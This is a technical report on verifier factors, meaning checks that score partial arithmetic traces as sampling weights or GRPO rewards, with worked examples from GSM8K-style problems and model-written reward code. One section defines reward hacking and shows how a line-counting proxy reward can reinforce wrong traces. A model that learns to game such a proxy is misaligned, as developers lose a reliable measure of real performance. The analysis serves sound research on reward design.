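# Model-written verifier factors: scoring partial computations in arithmetic and algebra as a reward signal

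## What is a verifier factor, and how does a score on unfinished work become a reward?

A verifier factor is a small check that scores the reasoning a language model writes on its way to an answer. A person or another language model may write the check. One check might count the lines in a solution, while another might find each equation and redo the arithmetic. Developers use these scores during generation, to favour some candidate solutions over others, and during training, as a reward. In this training, which is a form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a reward function grades each attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

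In this report, a verifier factor is one scoring check on a trace, which is the written reasoning between the question and the final answer. The term is not settled. The same sort of object is called a reward function in papers on training, a potential in papers on controlled text generation, and a "heuristic verifier" or "process verifier" elsewhere.

### Right answers and right steps

Much of the work on such checks uses grade-school arithmetic, particularly GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released it with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which also made an early attempt at scoring solutions automatically. The problems take between two and eight steps. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. A good trace has three calculations: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 12 × 8 = 96 cookies, and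 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each. Writing out the steps also helps a model get the answer right. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion parameters to give the answer with no working, its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

The simplest way to grade a trace is with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a typical one, which gives 1 if a program finds the final answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is easy to compute wherever the correct answers are already recorded, but it is coarse. Suppose a model working on the cookie problem writes a correct first line, then writes 12 × 8 = 76 on the second, and on the third correctly divides 76 by 16 to answer 4.75. The outcome reward gives all three lines the same 0 and doesn't show that the error is in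 the second.

An outcome reward can also err the other way, by rewarding a wrong trace. A model that adds the four and the two in the question gets 6, which happens to be the correct number of cookies, so its trace receives the full reward. A false positive is a wrong trace that a check accepts, and a false negative is a right trace that it rejects. Cobbe and colleagues found false positives when they labelled solutions by final answer alone, because some solutions reached the right number through flawed reasoning.

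A process reward depends on the intermediate steps. The main argument for it is that scoring the steps provides more information, which can separate traces that an outcome reward scores the same. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on an open mathematical model, argues that a single reward at the end may be neither sufficient nor efficient on complex problems. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) agree that step-level scores carry more information but say they are much harder to design, annotate and validate at scale.

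This report refers to two kinds of process check. A counting check scores how many lines, calculations or intermediate numbers a trace contains, without testing whether they are right. A value check compares an intermediate result with a value computed independently. On the faulty cookie trace, a counting check finds three calculations and gives it full marks, while a value check computes 96 where the trace has 76. The trace that adds four and two passes the value check, because 4 + 2 does equal 6, but loses marks on the counting check for being short. The number of lines is a surface feature, meaning a property that a trace can have whether or not its reasoning is sound, though surface features sometimes correlate with soundness.

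Either check can run before the answer exists, since the first two lines of the cookie problem already contain something to count and something to recompute. A partial computation is a trace, or the beginning of one, seen before or apart from its final answer. These factors differ from ordinary marking because they score partial computations.

### The same check as a weight and as a reward

A factor can enter the mathematics in two ways. In the first it is a weight. Write *p(y|x)* for the probability that a model gives trace *y* in reply to question *x*, and give each check a non-negative score φ. The developer then wants to draw traces from a reweighted version of the model:

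$$g(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\;p(y\mid x)\prod_i \phi_i(y)$$

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the form that Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use for generating computer code, database queries, planning goals and molecules. A weight of 1 leaves a trace alone, a weight of 2 doubles its odds against a trace of weight 1, and a weight of 0 forbids it. If every weight is 0 or 1, the target is what a patient person would get by generating traces and throwing away the rejects. *Z* is then the share that survives, so each accepted trace costs 1/*Z* attempts on average.

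Loula and colleagues let their checks score unfinished sequences as well as finished ones, provided that a check that gives zero to a beginning also gives zero to every possible continuation. This condition suits grammar rules, but it suits arithmetic less well because a model may write 12 × 8 = 76 and correct it on the next line. A check that gave zero at the error would reject a trace that was on its way to the right answer, so a low positive weight is safer in arithmetic.

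In the second form, each factor is a reward, and the total reward is their sum, *r(y)* = Σ *rᵢ(y)*. Training code usually uses this form. Ahmadi and colleagues add two formatting scores, a final-answer score and a score for whichever new check they are testing. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) adds a format term, an answer term and a reasoning term. Examples in the *TRL documentation*, the manual for Hugging Face's widely used training library, pass the trainer a list with an accuracy reward and a format reward.

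The product and the sum turn out to describe the same thing, provided that training includes one common ingredient. Left to maximise reward alone, a model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring trace, or on a few that tie. Developers therefore often charge the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the version they started from. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. With a penalty of strength β, the objective is

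$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show which model maximises it; *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof, which is short. Define a candidate optimum

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

and solve it for the reward: *r(y)* = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log *Z*. Put that into the objective and the terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

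$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best model.

When the reward is a sum of checks, the optimum is the reference model multiplied by one weight per check, φᵢ = exp(*rᵢ*/β), because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. For example, with β = 1, a counting check that gives 3 to a long trace and 1 to a short one multiplies the odds of the long trace against the short one by e² ≈ 7.4. If the short trace was ten times as likely under the reference model, it is still more likely, by about 10 to 7.4. Ruling out a trace entirely would take a weight of zero, which corresponds to a reward of minus infinity. No training run uses such a reward, so additive penalties make a trace less likely but don't rule it out.

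Korbak and colleagues conclude from this result that choosing the target distribution and approximating it are separate problems, and either can fail on its own. A developer can approximate the same target by training the model, or by filtering or reweighting its output without changing the model. If the counting check is a poor description of good arithmetic, both methods will approximate the wrong distribution.

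The word "factor" comes from a field in which the two forms have long lived side by side. Probabilistic programs are programs that make random choices and then reason about which choices fit the evidence. WebPPL, the small language that Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2014), in *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages*, teach, has a statement called "factor". Stuhlmüller, Hawkins and colleagues (2015), in *Coarse-to-Fine Sequential Monte Carlo for Probabilistic Programs*, define its argument as a score that the system adds to the log-probability of one run of the program. In their example the program guesses at the source of an observed value of 7, and the factor is minus three times the distance between guess and observation. A guess of 6 costs 3 on the log scale, so its weight is e⁻³, about a twentieth of the weight of a guess of 7. A check on a trace does the same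 with a trace in place of a program run. (Programmers also insert heuristic factors, which guide the search early and cancel out later.)

### How GRPO turns scores into learning

The formula for π\* describes a destination. Training methods move towards it in small steps, and the method behind most of the experiments on these checks is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model of comparable size, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt ought to score. GRPO does without the critic. For each question the current model writes a group of *G* traces, the reward functions score them, and the group's own average serves as the standard of comparison. The advantage of trace *i* is

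$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where *rᵢ* is the trace's own score, *r̄* is the average score in the group and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Every token in the trace (a token is a word or a piece of one) receives this same advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain by moving a token's probability, and a KL term pulls the model back towards the reference. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 traces per question; Ahmadi and colleagues, on a single consumer graphics card, sampled four.

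They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K. Their answer check gives −1.5 to a readable answer that is off by more than 20%. One of their counting checks, which a language model wrote during a search over possible rewards, gives 3 for three or more non-empty lines of reasoning, 2 for two lines and 1 for one line. Suppose the model tries a question four times and its answer is off by more than 20% each time. Three of the traces are long and the fourth has one line. All four follow the required format, so their format scores are equal and don't affect the comparison.

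| Trace | Answer score | Lines | Counting check | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 3 or more | 3 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| B | −1.5 | 3 or more | 3 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| C | −1.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.73 |
| D | −1.5 | 3 or more | 3 | 1.5 | 0.58 |

The mean total is 1.0, and the standard deviation is 0.87 if the sum of squared deviations is divided by four. Some programs divide by three instead, which gives advantages of 0.5 and −1.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on. The update reinforces three wrong traces and suppresses a fourth, based only on how many lines each has. The reinforced traces would include the cookie trace that contains 12 × 8 = 76.

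Without the counting check, all four totals would be −1.5, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question. Scoring intermediate work is useful because it provides a signal when the outcome reward doesn't distinguish between the answers. This is also why it is dangerous, since in those cases the model learns only from whatever the process check measures.

Making the bonus smaller does not help much. Each advantage is a score's distance from the group mean divided by the group's standard deviation, so if the counting check gave 0.03 and 0.01 instead of 3 and 1, the column on the right would not change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that this division favours questions on which correctness varies little. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks, credits the division with preserving a usable signal when rewards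 are sparse, because it emphasises differences among answers to the same question. But it also emphasises differences that come only from the bonus. One remedy, which Hugging Face offers as an option and attributes to *Part I*, is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of questions. If that standard deviation were 2, the advantages in the table would shrink to 0.25 and −0.75, and a bonus of a few hundredths would have little effect on them.

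When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the answer score outweighs length. Suppose only trace C is correct and the answer check adds 3 to its score. Its total becomes 4, against 1.5 for each of the others, and the advantages reverse to 1.73 for C and −0.58 for the rest. If all four traces are correct, the totals are 6, 6, 4 and 6 and the advantages are exactly those in the table, so the update suppresses a right answer because it was short. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are most likely on questions far too easy or far too hard for the model, and in those groups the count determines the advantages.

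*Knowledge-to-Verification* handles the first of these cases with a correctness gate, which gives the process bonus only when the final answer is right. With this gate, the four wrong traces would again receive equal rewards, and the model would learn nothing from them. Rewards for the four right traces would still differ by length.

The total in the table is the proxy reward, the score that training uses. The true reward measures what the designer wanted, here presumably sound arithmetic. Behaviour that raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward is reward hacking. A single update like the one in the table pushes the model in a direction not necessarily connected with arithmetic, though this alone is not reward hacking. A second feature of GRPO may push the same way. The standard objective averages over the tokens of each trace, so a wrong trace of 200 tokens receives half the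 penalty per token of a wrong trace of 100. *OR Else* credits a later variant, Dr. GRPO, with identifying an optimisation bias that can favour longer responses.

In GRPO, reading a reward as a weight works well enough as a guide to direction but poorly as a source of exact numbers. The KL coefficient in *DeepSeekMath* is 0.04, and at that strength the plain formula would turn a bonus of 2 into a factor of e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹. A run of 500 updates, the length Ahmadi and colleagues used, almost certainly stops far short of any such optimum. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's spread before combining them with the KL term, so the same bonus corresponds to a different weight on each question. Some developers drop the KL penalty altogether. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it, and Hugging Face's example settings include a coefficient of 0.001 for one method and zero for another.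 At zero, no finite weight corresponds to the reward, and the model is kept near its starting point by clipping, the small step size and the decision to stop training.

A count of lines depends on the steps but still gives one number for the whole trace, and basic GRPO applies that number equally to every token. So a process reward does not necessarily show which step was wrong. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version in which a process reward model scores each step. The method normalises all the step scores in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Suppose the three steps of the faulty cookie trace had normalised scores of 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5. Tokens in the first step would get −0.5, tokens in the second −1.0, and tokens in the third 0.5. The mistaken second step gets the largest penalty, and the correct division after it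 gets none. The correct first step is still penalised because it came before the mistake.

### Code, trained models and judges

GRPO's arithmetic is the same whether the scores come from a code check, a trained reward model or a model judge. A code check is a short program, such as a pattern match for digits around an operator or a routine that recomputes an equation. It takes very little compute and returns the same score for the same trace. Anyone can also read its rule, which Ahmadi and colleagues count as a main advantage of keeping rewards in readable Python. However, it misses anything its author did not foresee. A trained reward model is a neural network trained to predict quality from labelled examples. It can respond to a misread question, which counting digits cannot detect, but its scores depend on its labels, and in *DeepSeekMath* those labels came from a rule about whether the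 answer was correct. A model judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to criticise the work so far. Loula and colleagues list it, alongside type-checkers, test cases and simulators, as a source of weights that can run while the text is still being generated. It needs no special training, but every score requires a call to a model that may itself get the arithmetic wrong.

A learned verifier can also check less than it appears to. In an early example of scoring partial computations, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to estimate, after each token, the probability that the solution was correct. It learned more slowly than a version that scored only finished solutions, but eventually overtook it. However, a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, and verification remained effective even when the verifier was much smaller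 than the solver. They took this as a hint that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse heuristics to distinguish solutions.

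## How does a language model write such checks?

Designing a reward by hand is slow. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. A language model that can write code can do much of this work.

The developer's prompt usually describes the task and what the check can read, and includes a function signature that fixes the inputs and the type of output. A check for a robot reads positions and speeds, while one for arithmetic would read sample problems and traces. The prompt may also include a worked example or the results of earlier attempts. The model returns a short program that takes a state or a piece of text and outputs a number. Ahmadi and colleagues obtained their line-counting check for GSM8K this way.

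Ma and colleagues define the problem formally. Let *R* be the reward code, let 𝒜(*R*) be the behaviour that training produces under that reward, and let *F* be a measure of how well the behaviour does the task. The writing model should find the code that achieves

$$\max_R \; F\big(\mathcal{A}(R)\big)$$

Here *R* is the proxy reward and *F* is the true reward. Under this definition, a check's quality depends on the results of training on it. Code that looks sensible can therefore still be a bad check, and finding out requires a training run.

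### Reward code for robots

Robotics researchers developed the method in 2023. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position", an outline of the simulated world as Python classes, and a list of functions for computing distances and rotations. In some runs they also included, as an example, the most similar instruction from a library, with reward code known to work. GPT-4 returned a program that scores the robot's movement at each moment, so the robot can receive a reward for progress before it finishes the task.

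An interpreter then ran the program, and GPT-4 used any error message to repair it. This step cut the error rate from 10% to near zero, but it only finds programs that fail to run. Xie and colleagues relied on people to find programs that ran but rewarded the wrong thing. After each training run, a user watched videos of the robot and commented in ordinary language, and GPT-4 rewrote the code. Before any such comments, the generated code did about as well as expert-written rewards or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. On the harder task of stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when GPT-4 had been given an example for writing the first program. Without an example, the first programs were worse and the comments helped less.

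Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built, automates the feedback. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 candidate programs. Eureka trains a robot with each candidate and ranks the results by *F*. The best candidate then goes back into the prompt with a written record of how *F* and each component of the reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 more. The record includes the components because *F* alone doesn't show why a reward failed. A search lasts five rounds and produces 80 candidates. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task.

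Drawing many candidate programs protects against crashes. If half of all programs crashed, the chance that all 16 candidates did would be 1 in 65,536. Drawing many candidates helps much less when the model repeats the same misunderstanding in nearly all of them.

One program that Ma and colleagues print shows that this kind of revision can fix one mistake and introduce another. The task is to turn an object in a robot hand. An early version mistakenly gives more reward the farther the object is from the nearest fingertip. A revision fixes this with a term that shrinks as the distance grows, but it also adds a faulty penalty for spinning the object too fast. As printed, the penalty is largest just above the speed limit of 0.5, at almost 0.2, and falls to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so the robot is penalized less the further it exceeds the limit. A search that ranks whole programs by their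 results can keep a faulty term if the rest of the program works well enough.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert ones on 83% of 29 tasks. The 83% probably includes ties, because Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, which adds up to 24 of 29. The result is still strong, but the search needed access to *F* throughout and simulators fast enough to train a robot for every candidate reward. In arithmetic, *F* could be accuracy on problems held out of training, but each candidate would require training a language model.

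### Valuing an unfinished game

A function that values an unfinished game is closer to a check on partial computation, because it judges a position before anyone knows the result. In *Strategist*, Light, Cai and colleagues (2024) had a language model write such functions in Python. Each function takes a position and estimates how well every player will do from there. They preferred code to asking the model about each position, which would take many more model calls. In Avalon, a game of hidden identities, each player makes at least 20 moves, and looking ahead multiplies the number of positions to judge.

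The functions improve in a loop:

1. The program picks an existing function and plays games with it against other functions. During play, a tree search looks several moves ahead and produces its own estimate of who is winning.
2. It selects the positions where the estimates disagree most, describes them in words, and adds the intermediate values that the function computed there.
3. The language model proposes ideas for improvement, which go into a queue.
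4. The program draws an idea from the queue, and the language model rewrites a function to include it.
5. The new function plays a round-robin tournament against the best ones so far, and the change in its results becomes the score of the idea.

To choose an idea, the program can use a standard rule that balances ideas that have worked against ideas it has hardly tried:

$$\text{UCB}=\bar z+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

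where *z̄* is the idea's average improvement so far, *n* is the number of times the program has used it, *N* is the total for all ideas, and *c* sets how much to explore. Testing one idea at a time makes it easier to tell which change helped, and an idea that improved one function can be reused in another.

Light and colleagues print a sample function for the Game of Pure Strategy, in which both players bid a card from their hands for each prize card and the higher bid wins it. The function adds up the cards in each player's hand and treats the sum as points that player will go on to score. But players score points from the prizes they win, not from the cards they hold. Suppose the scores are level and two prizes remain, worth 10 and 1. One player holds 13 and 1, and the other holds 8 and 7. The function rates the second hand higher, by 15 to 14, although the first player can bid the 13 on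 the larger prize and win it whatever the opponent does. A search from this position would find that bid, so the feedback in the loop could expose the error.

Ten people played a total of 30 games of six-player Avalon, with one person and five of these agents in each game. The agents won about as often as the people did, but the sample is small. The agents also used a written guide for their conversation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the value functions.

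### Programs that cull partial text

*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies model-written checks to text while another model is still generating it. In its system, DisCIPL, a capable "planner" model (GPT-4o) reads the task and writes a probabilistic program, and a small "follower" model (Llama-3.2-1B) generates text under that program's control. The planner's prompt contained a tutorial on the programming language, a set of ready-made functions, and example programs for other types of task. If a program failed, the planner received the error message and tried again, up to three times.

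Each program has two main parts. A function called step() extends a candidate text and updates its weight, and a function called check() tests the finished text. One task asks for a sentence of 18 words with "Glasgow", "in" and "and" as the fourth, eighth and eleventh. The program starts 16 empty candidates. In the first step the follower writes three words for each, and the program forces "Glasgow" as the fourth and multiplies the candidate's weight by the probability that the follower gave to that word. "The students at Glasgow" keeps a reasonable weight, while "The big brown Glasgow" loses most of its weight. The program then normalises the weights *wᵢ* so that they sum to one and computes

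$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is 16 when the weights are equal and 1 when a single candidate has all the weight. If it falls below a threshold, the program draws a new set of 16 in proportion to weight. Copies of good candidates replace bad ones, and the next step extends every copy separately. This is sequential Monte Carlo, the method that Loula and colleagues used with checks written by people.

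Grand and colleagues tested DisCIPL on nine types of constrained sentences and paragraphs from an existing benchmark and on four puzzles of their own: a poem with eight lines of eight words each, a grant abstract with forbidden words, a shopping list within a budget, and a travel itinerary. The table gives the probability that the answer a system returns meets all the constraints.

| System | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
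|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| DisCIPL, final check only | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| DisCIPL, scoring and culling at each step | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| The same, with an expert's program in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

On sentence tasks, programs written by GPT-4o made a very small model more reliable than GPT-4o itself. On the five paragraph tasks, DisCIPL's plain average was 0.69 and GPT-4o's was 0.80, so the paragraph result is weaker than it looks. A model judge also rated DisCIPL's sentences less coherent, with an average of 5.7 out of 10 against 9.1 for GPT-4o's.

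The generated check() functions agreed closely with the correct tests, but using them alone on finished sentences scored only 0.11. A correct check helps little if the follower almost never writes anything that passes it. Scoring partial text does not fully explain the gap between this result and the one with step(), because step() can also force particular words or lengths.

Scoring too early can make results worse. On sentences that had to contain three given words, culling candidates at each step achieved 0.53, compared with 0.78 for the final check alone. The weights came from a general prompt for good sentences, which did not mention the required words. If the program compares candidates after every word, one that has just used an unusual required word gets a lower weight than one that has not used it yet, so the program tends to discard the candidate that made progress. Comparing candidates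 only after each has reached a required word avoids this problem, but GPT-4o tended to write word-by-word steps even when it had an expert program to copy.

None of these tasks tests mathematical reasoning, which Grand and colleagues mention only as future work. The closest is the shopping list, which may have at most seven ingredients and must cost less than $18. The expert program reads the price on each line, keeps a running total, gives the follower the remaining budget, and assigns weight zero to a list that goes over. A weight of zero is safe here, unlike in arithmetic, because adding items can't bring the total back under the limit. DisCIPL scored 0.50 on this task, GPT-4o 0.00 and o1 0.40, with only ten runs each. Because the program does the adding for the follower, the result is little evidence of how well a model-written check would judge a follower's own arithmetic.

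### Checklists and partial credit

The language model can also write its checks as questions, which another model then answers. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, call their version Soft-RLVR. They give a writing model an instruction and ask it for an exhaustive list of yes/no questions that a completely correct response must satisfy, most important first. Most lists have five to eight questions, and all are set before training starts. During training a verifier model answers each question about each response, and the reward is the fraction of yes answers.

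Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 56,000 prompts that ask for things such as a word limit or a banned word. Ordinary code can check these requirements exactly, so they could measure real progress on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 such prompts, while training on the model-written lists. The starting score was 73.9%. They then kept the verifier fixed, with GPT-OSS-20B answering the questions, and changed only the author of the checklists. After 200 steps the scores were:

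| Source of the checklist | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| The starting model | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.4% |
| The dataset's true constraints | 85.9% |

Training with the exact code checks reached 87.2%. So replacing DeepSeek R1's lists with the true constraints gained 3.5 points, and replacing the verifier with exact code gained another 1.3. With this verifier, errors in writing the checks lowered the score more than errors in applying them. But when the starting model was the verifier, DeepSeek R1's lists brought no improvement, and the final score was 73.8%. A larger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, raised the score for lists written by the starting model to 81.0%. Dash and colleagues report the best run from several learning rates, so small differences should be read with some caution.

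Paying for a fraction of the list has a cost. Dash and colleagues give the example of a request for two mystery books in a numbered list, with authors, reasons and a closing phrase. A response that omits the authors satisfies four of the five requirements and earns 0.8, although it fails the request. In symbols, let *Yₖ* be 1 if the response meets requirement *k* and 0 otherwise. Strict success is the product of the *K* marks and partial credit is their average. The difference is

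$$\Delta=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k Y_k-\prod_k Y_k$$

which is 0.8 for the response without authors. The benefit is lower noise. A verifier that judges the whole response gives a single yes or no, whose variance can be as high as 1/4. If the verifier's errors on separate items are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4*K*). Errors that tend to occur together reduce this benefit.

Dash and colleagues derive a condition under which the checklist gives a training update closer to the ideal one, the update that strict success would produce. For a response that fails the request, it is

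$$(1-q'+\alpha'\Delta)^2+\frac{1}{4K}\le 1-q$$

where *q* is the share of failed responses that the verifier rejects when it judges them whole, *q′* is the share of unmet items that it rejects, and α′ is *q′* plus the share of met items that it accepts, minus one. For GPT-OSS-20B they measured *q* = 0.662, *q′* = 0.717 and α′ = 0.590. With five items, the right side is 0.338. The left side is 0.32 for a response that meets two of them, 0.46 for three and 0.62 for four. The condition therefore fails for near misses, which become more common as a model improves.

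Training can still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With GPT-OSS-20B, checklists led to 84.2% after 500 steps, against 80.8% for whole-response judgments. With GPT-OSS-120B, whole-response judgments did slightly better, at 85.6% against 85.0%. These results fit the idea that averaging helps most when the verifier is noisy.

All of this concerns instructions whose requirements are mostly separate. The steps of a calculation depend on each other, and credit for them depends heavily on how the author words the questions. The cookie trace, for example, goes wrong at 12 × 8 = 76. If the questions are about whether each step has the correct value, the trace gets one mark out of three, because the 76 and the final 4.75 are both wrong. If they are about whether each line's arithmetic is correct, it gets two, because 76 ÷ 16 does equal 4.75.

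### Errors in writing a check

Some errors come from a missing requirement. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot told to open a cabinet, which it can do by pulling on the edge of the door, perhaps damaging it. They also asked a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, and it did so the wrong way up. After watching the video, a user asked for the torso to face the other way, and GPT-4 corrected the code. Better grading would not have helped, because a verifier checks only the requirements on its list.

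A model that writes checks can also invent a requirement. Dash and colleagues give the example of a prompt for three bullet points about Paris, with a checklist that includes whether the response is engaging. Part of the training reward then depends on something the user never requested. They instruct the model to include only essential questions but also to make the list exhaustive, and these instructions can conflict. Grand and colleagues found a case where an invented requirement made the task impossible. The task was to write a sentence of exactly 102 characters, but the planner's program generated 102 characters and then required a punctuation mark, so every sentence had 103 characters and no error message appeared.

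The hardest error to notice is a check that measures a correlate of the goal instead of the goal itself, such as the total of the cards in a player's hand or the number of lines in a solution. A correlate often agrees with the goal on the examples in the prompt, so the code runs and gives plausible scores. In arithmetic, a three-line solution to a three-step problem is probably better than a one-line solution, at least until the model being trained learns that extra lines raise its score. Comparing candidates by their results, as Eureka does, would rule out a correlate that lowers *F* by the end of a training run, but not one whose damage appears only in a longer run.

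## What do checks on intermediate arithmetic and algebra catch, and what do they miss?

A bakery bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls, sells 70 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 2. How many bags does it fill? The answer is 13. The problem is small enough to score by hand, so it makes a convenient test for four checks:

- The count is the number of different intermediate results in a trace, leaving out the final answer and any number in the question.
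- Recomputation works out the left side of every equation and gives the share of equations that are true.
- The provenance check looks at every operand (a number that goes into a calculation) and gives the share that come from the question or from an earlier line.
- The reference match takes the values in a worked solution, here 96, 26 and 13, and gives the share that appear anywhere in the trace.

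The count checks how many items there are, while recomputation and the reference match check values. The provenance check only traces each number to its source, without doing any arithmetic.

### Six traces for one problem

| Trace | Answer | Count | Recomputation | Provenance | Reference match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 12×8=96, 96−70=26, 26÷2=13 | Right | 2 | 3/3 | 6/6 | 3/3 |
| Slip: 12×8=86, 86−70=16, 16÷2=8 | Wrong | 2 | 2/3 | 6/6 | 0/3 |
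| Wrong plan: 12×8=96, 96+70=166, 166÷2=83 | Wrong | 2 | 3/3 | 6/6 | 1/3 |
| Irrelevant sums: 1+1=2, 5+5=10, 10+10=20, 20+20=40, so 13 | Right | 3 | 4/4 | 4/8 | 1/3 |
| One line: (12×8−70)÷2=13 | Right | 0 | 1/1 | 4/4 | 1/3 |
| Another route: 70÷2=35, 96÷2=48, 48−35=13 | Right | 2 | 3/3 | 5/6 | 2/3 |

The count is highest for the irrelevant sums and lowest for the one-line solution. It is 2 for the correct trace, the slip and the wrong plan. If these six traces formed a GRPO group and the count were the only reward, the advantages would be 1.30 for the irrelevant sums, −2.04 for the one-line solution and 0.19 for each of the others, right or wrong. Training on a count might still help a model that writes too little, but this would need to be tested.

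Recomputation detects and locates the slip, because only 12 × 8 = 86 is false. The next two lines are calculated correctly from wrong numbers. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls these accumulation errors, meaning steps that are valid in isolation but rest on a wrong premise. Recomputation doesn't penalize accumulation errors, so this trace loses one mark in three, and a longer trace would lose a smaller share. The reference match gives the same trace no marks, because the 86 makes every later value wrong.

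The wrong plan adds the 70 rolls instead of subtracting them, but recomputation gives it full marks because its three equations are all true. Cobbe and colleagues print real solutions like this. One problem asks how much food three German Shepherds and two bulldogs need in a week if each German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms a day and each bulldog eats 3. A model with 175 billion parameters wrote 5 × 7 = 35, 3 × 7 = 21 and 35 + 21 = 56. The arithmetic is right, but the solution leaves out the number of dogs, and the correct answer is 147.

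The provenance check marks down the irrelevant sums without needing a worked solution, because the question contains no 1 or 5. It then accepts 10 and 20 because earlier lines produced them, so the trace still gets half marks. A stricter version could also require some calculation to produce the final answer, and would reject this trace because no calculation in it produces 13.

Provenance checks also catch miscopied numbers. A trace that turns 12 trays into 21 and writes 21 × 8 = 168 passes recomputation but fails a provenance check, because 21 is not in the question. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found errors of this kind when they put larger numbers into GSM8K problems. With numbers in the millions, 4 of 100 sampled responses from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, contained a copying error, such as writing 1,337,042 as 13,337,042.

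The check also has false negatives. The other correct route loses a mark for using 96 without writing down 12 × 8, a step most readers would supply themselves. Facts from outside the question can also cause false negatives, such as the 7 in the dog-food problem, which comes from the word "week", and the 12 in the cookie problem, which comes from "dozen". *DAG-Math* (2025) links each step of a solution to the steps it depends on, and allows a step with no links to come from the problem or from background knowledge. Some such exception is necessary, but if applied leniently it would also admit the 1 and the 5. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) instead puts the rule in a prompt, telling the model to use only values from the problem or from earlier steps and to state which ones each step uses. The model may not comply, but a trace that lists its premises is easier to check.

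Of the four checks, only the reference match marks down the wrong plan, but it needs a worked solution and also marks down any departure from that solution. The other correct route never produces 26, so it loses a third of its marks. The one-line solution gets 1/3, the same as the wrong plan and the irrelevant sums.

Combining checks helps somewhat. Multiplying the recomputation and provenance scores ranks the traces sensibly except for the wrong plan, which gets 1, the same as the correct trace and the one-line solution. The other route gets 0.83, the slip 0.67 and the irrelevant sums 0.5.

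### Finding the equations

The scores in the table apply only if a program can read every equation. Cobbe and colleagues made this easier in GSM8K by adding calculation annotations, which repeat a calculation in a fixed format between double angle brackets. They generated the annotations with hand-written rules and a fine-tuned language model. The annotations are very unlikely to contain mistakes, but the process often skipped lines it could have annotated.

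During training, the annotations are ordinary text. During testing, when the model writes an annotation, a calculator evaluates the expression before the equals sign and overwrites the model's result. If the evaluation fails or takes too long, the model continues without the calculator's help. This is a value check that corrects the trace instead of scoring it. For example, it would change the 86 in an annotated 12 × 8 = 86 to 96. It did not help with the dog-food solution, even though all three lines of that solution carry annotations.

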